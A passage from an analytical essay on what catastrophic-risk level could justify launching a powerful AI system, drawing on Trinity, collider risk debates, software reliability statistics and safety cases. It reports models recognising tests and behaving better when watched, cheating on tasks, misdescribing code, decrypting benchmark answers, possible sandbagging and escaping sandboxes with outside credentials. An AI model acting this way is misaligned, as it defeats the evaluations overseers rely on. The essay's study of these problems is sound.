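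In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the project. She reported that he had decided to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than 3 in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In April 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the theoretical work, where the figure came from. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the analysis was definitive and did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities.

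The figure is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the test was, but better evidence of how much danger Compton would have accepted. Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the interview, although it made him look willing to gamble with humanity, and concludes that Compton probably did give the figure. If so, a senior scientist thought the Allied war effort could justify a risk of at most about 3 in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths, in a war that killed tens of millions.

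The developer's 2 percent is almost 6,700 times Compton's limit. A developer who adopted that limit would need 99.9997 percent confidence before launching. Compton gave his figure long after the event, and one man's view has no special authority. But Kent notes that the magazine's readers do not seem to have objected, perhaps because they found the risk acceptable or because the danger had passed.

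### The Brookhaven collider

The second occasion was in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The main fear was of strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb one nucleus after another, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

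Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, reported to the laboratory's director that the danger was firmly excluded. For strange matter to be dangerous, it would have to be stable, small pieces of it would have to survive, a collision would have to produce one, and that piece would have to be negatively charged. They considered each condition unlikely and compared producing strange matter in such hot collisions to making an ice cube in a furnace.

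This team and a group at the European laboratory CERN then looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Busza and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei had collided there about 10²⁸ times, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC over ten years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist.

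Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon might move so fast that it would break up before doing any harm, whereas one made by two opposing beams at RHIC could be almost at rest. They therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would collect in newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers do not see that many unexplained explosions, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. Multiplied by the experiment's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, this gives an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the total risk.

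In the revised version of their paper, Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to put an upper limit on the risk of 2 in 100 billion under the assumptions they preferred and 1 in 100,000 under more cautious ones. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the Moon's survival gave no useful limit.

#### From small probabilities to expected deaths

Kent multiplied these bounds by the 6 billion people then alive. A bound of 2 in 100 million means up to 120 expected deaths, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 means up to 60,000. He thought it clear that the government would not have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, for example through radiation.

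A 2 in 100 million chance of killing all 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, given two assumptions. The first is that the death of *N* people is at least *N* times as bad as the death of one. The second is that a gamble is no better than its average outcome, which holds for anyone who is neutral or averse to risk. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Anyone who rejects the comparison needs to say which assumption fails, and Kent reports no such explanation.

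The physicists had described their results in much more comforting terms. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that period, their bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to one expected destruction of the Earth, so, as Kent points out, it allows a high probability of disaster. The first version of the Brookhaven paper described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

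Kent later suggested how such able physicists could have made this mistake. If a catastrophe at RHIC had been almost certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is so small that the matter looks settled. But if the probability of catastrophe was only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets falls to one, and the Moon survives with a probability of 37 percent. Its survival therefore all but rules out a near-certain catastrophe but is consistent with a 1 in 10,000 risk. An AI developer can make the same mistake by relying on evidence that would be very surprising if the system were sure to fail but is entirely normal if the risk is 2 percent.

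After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven team removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own. By Kent's account, however, the government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version. He knew of no effort to obtain approval again, and the laboratory's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

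#### A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year

To find a better standard, Kent turned to the UK's rules for nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, so he took five as representative. If killing everyone must be rarer in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit is

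10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

This is a societal risk curve with *a* = 1, and it is about 1,000 times stricter than the line through HSE's point because it starts from a stricter rule. Kent then added future generations. If about 10 billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives equally with present ones lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. The same waste rules already require operators to protect future people at least as well as those alive now, but they cover people who will exist, and preventing people from existing may not be a comparable harm.

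Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out a further problem with arguments from survival. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have not been destroyed, however common destruction is. They therefore use the time at which the Earth formed instead. If disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Natural catastrophes are therefore very unlikely to occur more than about once per billion years. Natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, so the yearly risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹². Tegmark and Bostrom call this reassuringly small, though it is 1,000 times Kent's first limit.

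Cosmic rays have repeated the collider experiment for billions of years, but AI developers have no comparable natural record of launches to study. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their bounds do not generally apply to disasters that only certain technologies make possible.

The 2 percent also differs from the collider figures because it is an estimate of the true risk, while they are upper bounds. The physicists believed that the true risk was essentially zero and were arguing about the largest risk that the evidence could not exclude. Kent thinks such a bound is enough on its own only if people would still go ahead knowing that the true risk was equal to it. The developer's 2 percent corresponds to 164 million expected deaths, about 2,700 times the higher of the two collider figures, and the developer has no further argument that the true risk is zero.

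### How far the comparison holds

Most of the figures in the first table come from technologies with long records. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail because they have watched millions of them, and investigators study every crash. Nobody has a comparable record for systems that could overpower humanity. A developer can fairly object that no new technology could show a failure rate of one in a billion. But the missing record is a reason to be less confident in the estimate, not to accept a higher risk.

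Some actual failure rates have also been higher than the official figures. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle on each flight, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Civil reactors have had at least five core meltdowns, three of them at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, a rate more than twice the US benchmark. A failure rate of one in a billion flight hours cannot be tested directly, because a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

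These gaps weaken any claim that other industries achieve their targets, but commercial aviation's actual record is still far better than 98 percent. Price estimates about one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights and suggests this as a very crude upper bound on risk for a technology that threatens the species. The Shuttle is the closest match for the developer's confidence. Its engineers would have been about 99 percent confident of each flight, and it carried seven volunteers.

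Besides setting numerical limits, the FAA allows manufacturers to guard against design errors with a disciplined development process, because it recognises that they cannot test every state of a complex system. The process must be more rigorous where a failure would be worse. The FAA also normally requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. This rule may be more useful to an AI developer than the one-in-a-billion limit. A launched system whose goals nobody can correct fails the rule if one fault in those goals is enough to cause disaster. To meet the rule, the developer would have to keep some independent means of stopping the system, and giving the system broad authority would then no longer count as a launch.

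A more serious objection is that the benefits differ. The collider offered knowledge, and people who live near a nuclear waste site may gain nothing from it. A successful AI launch might prevent many of the 62 million ordinary deaths each year. If the only alternative were never to launch, someone who counts only present people could hardly refuse a one in a trillion risk (0.008 expected deaths) for that benefit. We cannot settle this case with the limits for factories, because regulators set them for activities that save few lives.

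Kent accepts part of this objection. Benefits can justify a risk, but they cannot make it negligible, and he notes that the collider's defenders had claimed the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking. A developer who relies on the benefits should likewise argue that the risk is worth taking rather than claim that the system is safe. People would then have reason to ask who benefits, who decides, and whether a safer route exists.

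Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test". It allows a human-made extinction risk that is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, which Kent puts at around 1 in a billion a year. He is not persuaded, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die naturally. The developer would fail this test too, since a 2 percent risk equals about 20 million years of asteroid risk.

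Critics also told Kent that limits as strict as his would halt progress. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and a gradual series of experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on collider risk a great deal. The British approach also depends on what further work could achieve, because it requires a tolerable risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. If Bostrom is right about how fast safety improves once the system exists, a pause of a few months would prevent more expected deaths than it caused, so the developer could not call a 2 percent risk as low as reasonably practicable.

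Major surgery is the familiar activity that comes closest to 95 to 99 percent. Patients sometimes accept a few percent risk of death, though only for themselves. Even then, a surgeon who could halve the risk by waiting a month would normally wait if the patient could.

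## What passing every test can show

A developer who takes more time to make a system safer needs to check whether the risk has fallen, and the most direct way is to test the system. The developer learns little from a system passing every test unless an unsafe system would probably have failed at least one. How likely an unsafe system is to fail depends on the number of tests, how closely they match the conditions after launch, and whether the system can tell that it is being tested.

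### Independent tests that resemble real use

In the best case, each test is an independent trial under exactly the conditions the system will meet in use. If the system fails each test with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a perfect record satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

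*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes all *n* tests, 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1 percent, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. The 99 percent bound is 4.6/*n*. A single failure among the *n* tests raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/*n*.

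If each test were a full rehearsal of the launch, including everything the system will do afterwards, 150 clean tests would be enough to bound the risk at 2 percent, the risk that remains at 98 percent confidence. But a test usually covers much less, such as one task or one decision. Suppose the system will make a million decisions after launch, and any of them could cause catastrophe. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, the failure rate per decision must be below about 2 in 100 million. Showing that takes 150 million clean tests, or 150 for every decision the system will make.

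A bound is not yet the single probability that a launch decision needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test record. Someone who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance and then sees no failures in *t*₀ hours should give a probability of

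*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

to another *t* hours without failure. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

The table applies this formula to ten years of operation. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers here because they can run many copies of a system at once.

| Confidence in ten years without failure | Failure-free testing needed | With 1,000 copies |
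|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 years | 10 weeks |
| 98% | 490 years | 6 months |
| 99% | 990 years | 1 year |
| 99.9997%, Compton's limit | 3.3 million years | 3,300 years |

Under ideal conditions, a company could reach 95 to 99 percent confidence by testing alone, but not Compton's standard. Even then, running many copies at once only partly substitutes for a longer test, because running 1,000 copies for six months does not show how one copy will behave in its tenth year.

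### Proving that software almost never fails

Software for aircraft and reactors has to meet a far stricter standard than 98 percent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

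Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether fixing bugs could shorten the wait. Programmers usually test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test it again, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates from the improvement so far. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 fixes, but just finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

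Progress slows as testing continues because common faults show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault might be than the old one.

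Other kinds of evidence helped less than Littlewood and Strigini would have liked. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a program, which may not match the real program or its surroundings. Good test results combined with a good record for the company's methods justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers who achieved such extreme reliability would not know it until after a great deal of use. The committee that wrote the aviation standard had a similar view and set no numerical limit for software errors.

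Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that nobody needs to rely on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

Computers became much faster over the next two decades, which made very long simulated tests practical. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says the pair's earlier message still holds, because even with enough tests, engineers must ask whether the software that runs them works and whether the check that marks each answer right or wrong is reliable. The paper also corrects readers who thought the pair had set a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends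 on the system, the evidence and the level of confidence required.

These results do not rule out 98 percent confidence in an AI system, a comparatively modest target. The larger obstacle for an AI developer is having to assume that the tests resemble real use.

### Conditions the tests never sampled

People can correct the system during testing but not after launch, so at least one condition always changes. A system that behaves well only under supervision would pass every test.

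Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that launch puts the system in conditions that differ in some important way from all the tests, and a 20 percent chance that it fails catastrophically there. The total risk is

0.95 × (risk under tested conditions) + 0.05 × 0.20.

The second term is 1 percent. Three million clean tests may push the first term below one in a million, but they don't change the second, so the total stays at about 1 percent however many tests the system passes. That is half of the 2 percent the developer allows for everything that could go wrong. At 99 percent confidence, it would be the full 2 percent.

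Both inputs are judgements, and 5 percent may be too low for a system that is about to receive powers no earlier system had. If the chance of important new conditions is 50 percent, the same calculation gives a risk of 10 percent. To stay within 2 percent, the developer would then need to use tests from the old conditions to show that the risk of failure in the new ones is below 4 percent. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more cautious method, which treats failure as certain if a key assumption is false. A 5 percent chance of untested conditions then counts as a 5 percent risk of failure.

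Bridge builders prepare for unfamiliar conditions by testing beyond the expected load. This works because they know what stresses a bridge and because a small increase in load usually has a small effect. According to Littlewood and Strigini, neither is normally true of software. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to measure the differences between sites well enough to predict reliability at one from tests at another.

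AI developers try to narrow the gap by making tests harder and more realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company's tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but says its alignment testing "still has limits". Such tests should reduce the 5 percent in the calculation, though by how much is a matter of judgement.

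Butler and Finelli found one case in which extreme reliability can be tested. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they can check the system against the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days. Real opportunities to seize power may be just as rare, so a developer could in principle stage thousands of imitations in a short time. These tests would be informative only if each imitation were convincing enough for the system to treat it as real.

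### When the system recognises the test

Before testing, suppose a developer gives a 10 percent probability to the system being unsafe. A safe system always passes. An unsafe one passes with probability 0.9, because it usually recognises the test and behaves well. Among 1,000 such systems, all 900 safe ones pass, and so do 90 of the 100 unsafe ones. The probability that a system that passes is unsafe is

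90 / (900 + 90) = 9.1 percent.

Passing has raised the developer's confidence only from 90 to 90.9 percent. A developer who was already 98 percent confident would move to 98.2.

| Chance that an unsafe system passes | Risk after passing, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 18% | 2.0% |
| 9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

To raise confidence from 90 to 98 percent, the tests must therefore catch more than four out of five unsafe systems.

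Adding more tests may reduce the risk very little, because a system that recognises one test will probably recognise others of the same kind. If each test had an independent 10 percent chance of catching an unsafe system, passing 17 tests would bring the risk below 2 percent. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an unsafe system recognises every test and passes them all, and that otherwise it has an even chance of passing each one. It still passes the first test with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But the probability that it passes ten tests in a row is just over 0.8, and the risk after ten passes is 8.2 percent. A million more tests of this kind would barely change that figure, since almost every unsafe system that passes the first ten recognises them all.

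Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation for withholding the full results of a test suite about extreme situations. In all three core scenarios, the model often said it thought it was being tested. The other scenarios were similar variants, so Anthropic expected the model to be suspicious throughout and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. The variants therefore added little to the evidence the three core scenarios gave about real emergencies.

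Software engineers have had several teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have by chance. One reason is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so different teams' programs tend to fail on the same ones.

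Long testing can miss such shared failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. An AI developer who counts similar tests as independent risks the same error.

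### How often current models recognise tests

Anthropic's most recent models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

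Researchers can look for a model's awareness of being tested in its internal activity as well as in its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures from the company's system card, which describes a model's tests and their results. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the transcripts of a behavioural audit. A judge then looked for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice.

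| Model | Transcripts with such awareness |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages do not give the chance that an unsafe system passes, which is the number missing from the Bayesian calculation. cheema points out that the card has little or no information on whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and finds the wording unclear even about how common awareness was. A model might suspect a test in 43 percent of transcripts and still act exactly as it would elsewhere, as Anthropic asks it to.

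A model does not always say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises an earlier Anthropic assessment that compared a model's output with its internal signals turn by turn. The assessment found clear signs of awareness in 7.6 percent of turns, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. The model mentioned a test in only about one in seven of the clear cases, so someone reading only the output would have missed most of them.

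*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. The models were given a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated at nearly the same rate either way, 57 percent without the line and 53 percent with it.

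This difference greatly changes how much a clean record shows. A system that cheats 34 percent of the time has a 1.6 percent chance of passing ten independent tests, while one that cheats 7 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance. If the developer starts with a 10 percent probability that the system cheats at the given rate, ten clean tests lower that probability to 0.2 percent in the first case but only to 5.1 percent in the second. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The result comes from one artificial environment, and an explicit statement is a much stronger hint than most tests contain.

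Marking the tests was difficult too. In a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 at first looked so honest that peralice suspected the automatic graders were producing false alarms. Closer inspection showed that the model had described some of its solutions inaccurately, in ways that hid what its code did. Littlewood and Strigini identified this problem in 2011: when tests are easy to run, the doubt shifts to whether the answers are marked correctly.

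When a model recognises a test, the results can mislead about its abilities as well as its conduct. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which would make it look better at research than it was. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model could instead deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, for instance to make its own deployment more likely. The Risk Report also says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

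Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives milder evidence. It mentions "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how graders would mark the output, but says these appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour. The trend in spoken awareness is also uncertain for that model. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that one set of measurements showed an increase and another a decrease, and that Anthropic believed the first. Anthropic later reported significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

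### When a test has real effects

Business Standard reports that, according to OpenAI, the models behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. An evaluation of dangerous abilities can therefore cause harm if the barriers around it fail.

Incidents in tests also changed Anthropic's published view of the risk from its models. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had assessed its most capable general-access model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity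 evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which had the best score to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, kept the rating at "low".

Both ratings are words, so it is hard to say how much the probability changed. But the company became more worried because of incidents that its evaluations were not supposed to cause, and these gave it information about conditions the designers had not meant to test. Such incidents may be a better guide to the untested 5 percent of conditions than another thousand clean runs.

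### What weaker systems can teach

If developers can find dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and correct it, the evidence looks better than the calculations above suggest. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to isolate a model's actions from other systems. Most of the scenarios could not be solved without leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

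A fall of more than 90 percent over three models is strong evidence that developers can change this behaviour, at least in tests. It is less clear how much of the fall carries over to real use, because the model with the lowest rate is also the most likely to suspect it is being tested. If recognising tests lowered Mythos 5.2's rate about fivefold, as in peralice's experiment, its rate would otherwise be about 15 percent. That is still well below the earlier 39 percent, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. Even at 3.1 percent, the model broke the boundary in more than 50 scenarios.

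Testing has diminishing returns because developers can correct the failures their tests reveal, which leaves the ones that rarely appear or that the system hides.

Gradual increases in capability have a further advantage, because each model works under real conditions, often at a huge scale, while people can still correct it. For a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success next time, starting from ignorance, as

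(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A developer would need 18 successes in a row to reach 95 percent confidence, 48 to reach 98 percent and 98 to reach 99 percent. Only comparable launches would count, and ordinary product releases are not comparable.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that a product can become very reliable through small steps if engineers understand how its parts interact and run each version long enough to get a convincing record. Even then, strengthening one part of a machine can shift the strain to another. AI companies release new versions quickly by this standard. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after it released the previous versions.

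A record of safe steps can also lower the total risk that remains without making the next step safer. Suppose capability will rise in 20 steps, and there is a 50 percent chance that the training method has a fatal flaw, which is equally likely to become active at any one of those steps. The risk of the first step is 2.5 percent. After ten safe steps, the probability of a flaw has fallen to 33 percent, but any flaw must now appear in one of the ten remaining steps, so the risk of the next step has risen to 3.3 percent.

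*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* argues, without calculations, that as models become more capable, the absence of a major disaster only modestly offsets the underlying rise in risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published on thezvi, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. In discussing biological risks, however, it doubts that Anthropic's method of comparing each model with the last would catch a dangerous jump in advance.

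How much a clean history lowers the risk depends on how likely a flawed method is to produce visible failures before a fatal one. If the chance is nine in ten, a clean history would lower a 10 percent risk to 1.1 percent. If it is one in ten, the risk would fall only to 9.1 percent, the same as for a system that recognises tests. The history of 2026 is not clean, so a developer has failures to learn from and to consider when deciding whether to launch.

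### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, and their methods could help most where behaviour is misleading. In the example where an unsafe system has a 90 percent chance of passing the tests, suppose an internal examination would catch half of the unsafe systems that pass. The chance of missing an unsafe system would then fall to 45 percent, and a clean result on both would lower the risk that the system is unsafe from 10 to 4.8 percent. Lowering that risk to 2 percent would require an examination that catches about 80 percent of the unsafe systems that pass. These figures assume that the examination never flags a safe system.

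Researchers have used these methods to detect when models suspected they were being tested but didn't say so, and they can also try to suppress the suspicion. When Anthropic reduced internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic therefore thinks the model may be somewhat more willing to take part in harmful misuse in deployment than its tests suggest.

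A more innocent explanation is that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would do the same with real requests, and the suppression damaged a useful habit. thezvi thinks researchers could check this fairly easily. He also notes that the method reduced how often the model mentioned tests but had little effect on awareness it did not express.

Experiments like this come closest to measuring how much recognizing a test improves a model's results, which the Bayesian calculation needs. They still fall far short of establishing the 80 percent detection rate. Suspecting a test is different from having a dangerous goal, and a method that detects the suspicion may miss the goal. An AI judge produced the final scores behind the Mythos 5.2 figures, so the developer would also need to know how often that judge misses a case.

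## Building a safety argument and adding up its doubts

Clean test results, an examination of a model's internal activity and a record of safe earlier models each provide partial evidence about whether a system's goals are safe. To reach a single confidence figure, such as 98 percent, the developer has to combine them into one argument and work out how much doubt is left.

### The parts of a safety case

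Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a report that makes an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will be used. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars now use them too.

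A safety case divides a top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. It must also include an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, we can't conclude from 10,000 clean tests that a system will never seize power unless the tests resembled situations in which it could. Feakins and colleagues find this argument missing from a published template for AI and cyberattacks, which presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks but no argument connecting the two.

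A safety case should also record the objections its writers considered. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, call such objections "defeaters". Their *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) advises writers to search for defeaters while writing the case, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. Any defeater the writers cannot resolve stays in the case as a residual doubt that somebody has to knowingly accept.

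### Five premises about a system's goals

The developer who is 98 percent confident already has a top claim, which is that the system will never cause catastrophic failure, given the authority and safeguards described earlier. If this claim rests on the system's goals, the argument needs about five premises.

| Premise | Possible evidence | An objection to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes what people want | Outside review, and hard cases worked through in advance | It may omit something that matters only when a system is very powerful |
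| Training produced goals that match the specification | Behaviour in tests, examination of internal activity | A system that aims at approval could look the same |
| The goals stay the same as the system's abilities grow | Results from a series of weaker models | The new system has options that none of the weaker ones had |
| The system is not gaming the evidence | Checks for evaluation awareness, comparison of tests with real use | The checks may miss awareness that the system does not express |
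| Successors that the system builds keep its goals | Trials in which it trains weaker models | It may be no better at passing on goals than its own developer was |

The top claim needs all five premises. If the specification is wrong, for example, perfect training only makes the system pursue the wrong outcome more reliably. The premise about successors is easy to overlook, but this developer plans to let the system write software and direct other AI systems, so the system could soon have successors. The premise about gaming concerns the evidence rather than the system. If it is false, the system may still be safe, but the developer loses most of its reasons for thinking so.

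A published example with a similar structure is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving. In debate training, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This is meant to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check directly. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. Its safety case rests on four claims:

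- The agent has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The sketch breaks the vague premise that training worked into narrower claims that researchers can study, and it lists the open problems they must solve before the argument is convincing. The argument does not apply to a launch, because it relies on people being able to catch and correct the occasional lies of a "mostly honest" system and to keep retraining it.

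### How doubts about the premises combine

Suppose the developer is 99 percent confident in each of the five premises and the doubts are independent. The probability that all five are true is

0.99⁵ = 0.951, or 95.1 percent.

Even if the premises are not independent, the answer cannot be far below this. The doubt about the whole argument is at most the sum of the separate doubts, here 5 percent, and it reaches that sum only if no two premises can be false together. It is at least as large as the largest single doubt, here 1 percent, and equals it if the premises are either all true or all false. Confidence in the whole argument is therefore between 95 and 99 percent.

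| Premises | Confidence in each | Confidence in all, if independent | Range for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77.4% | 75–95% |
| 5 | 98% | 90.4% | 90–98% |
| 5 | 99% | 95.1% | 95–99% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 98–99.6% |
| 20 | 99% | 81.8% | 80–99% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 98–99.9% |

To be 98 percent confident in the whole argument, the developer needs about 99.6 percent confidence in each of its five premises. If an outside reviewer accepts that figure for four of them but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the system is gaming the evidence, the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument is between 93.4 and 95 percent. Removing every doubt about the other four premises could not raise it above 95 percent, so the developer should work on the doubt about gaming first.

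People who assess the premises separately can easily count the same doubt twice. One expert may lower the probability of the premise about training because the system might have gamed the tests, while another lowers the probability of the premise about gaming for the same reason. To avoid this, each assessor should estimate how likely a premise is *given that the premises already assessed are true*. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that all five premises hold, without assuming that they are independent.

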